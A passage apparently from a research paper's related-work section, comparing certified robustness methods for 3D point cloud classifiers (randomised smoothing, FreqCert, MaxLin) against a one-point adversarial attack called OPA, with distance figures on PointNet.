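Other certified methods limit the distance instead. Randomised smoothing repeatedly adds random noise to all the coordinates and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions, which gives a guarantee for changes up to a certain l2 norm. A point inside the cube from −1 to 1 can move up to 2√3, or about 3.46, so a guarantee for one arbitrary shift within the cube needs a radius at least that large. This explains why randomised smoothing had a certified accuracy of 0% for 30 shifted points. Most of OPA's examples move the point outside the cube, where even this radius might not be enough.

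*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) introduced FreqCert, which also guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same for any change within an l2 limit. It divides a cloud of 1,024 points into 32 overlapping sub-clouds of 128 points, chosen by their frequencies. This kind of guarantee suits attacks that move many points slightly, but it covers an OPA example only if the limit is larger than the distance the point moved, which averages at least 0.845 on PointNet.

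*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) presents MaxLin, which calculates bounds on an existing network's outputs without adding a vote. Its tests on PointNet, including a version that takes only 16 points, allow each coordinate to change by at most 0.005. On average, OPA moves its point by at least 0.488 along one axis, nearly a hundred times that limit.
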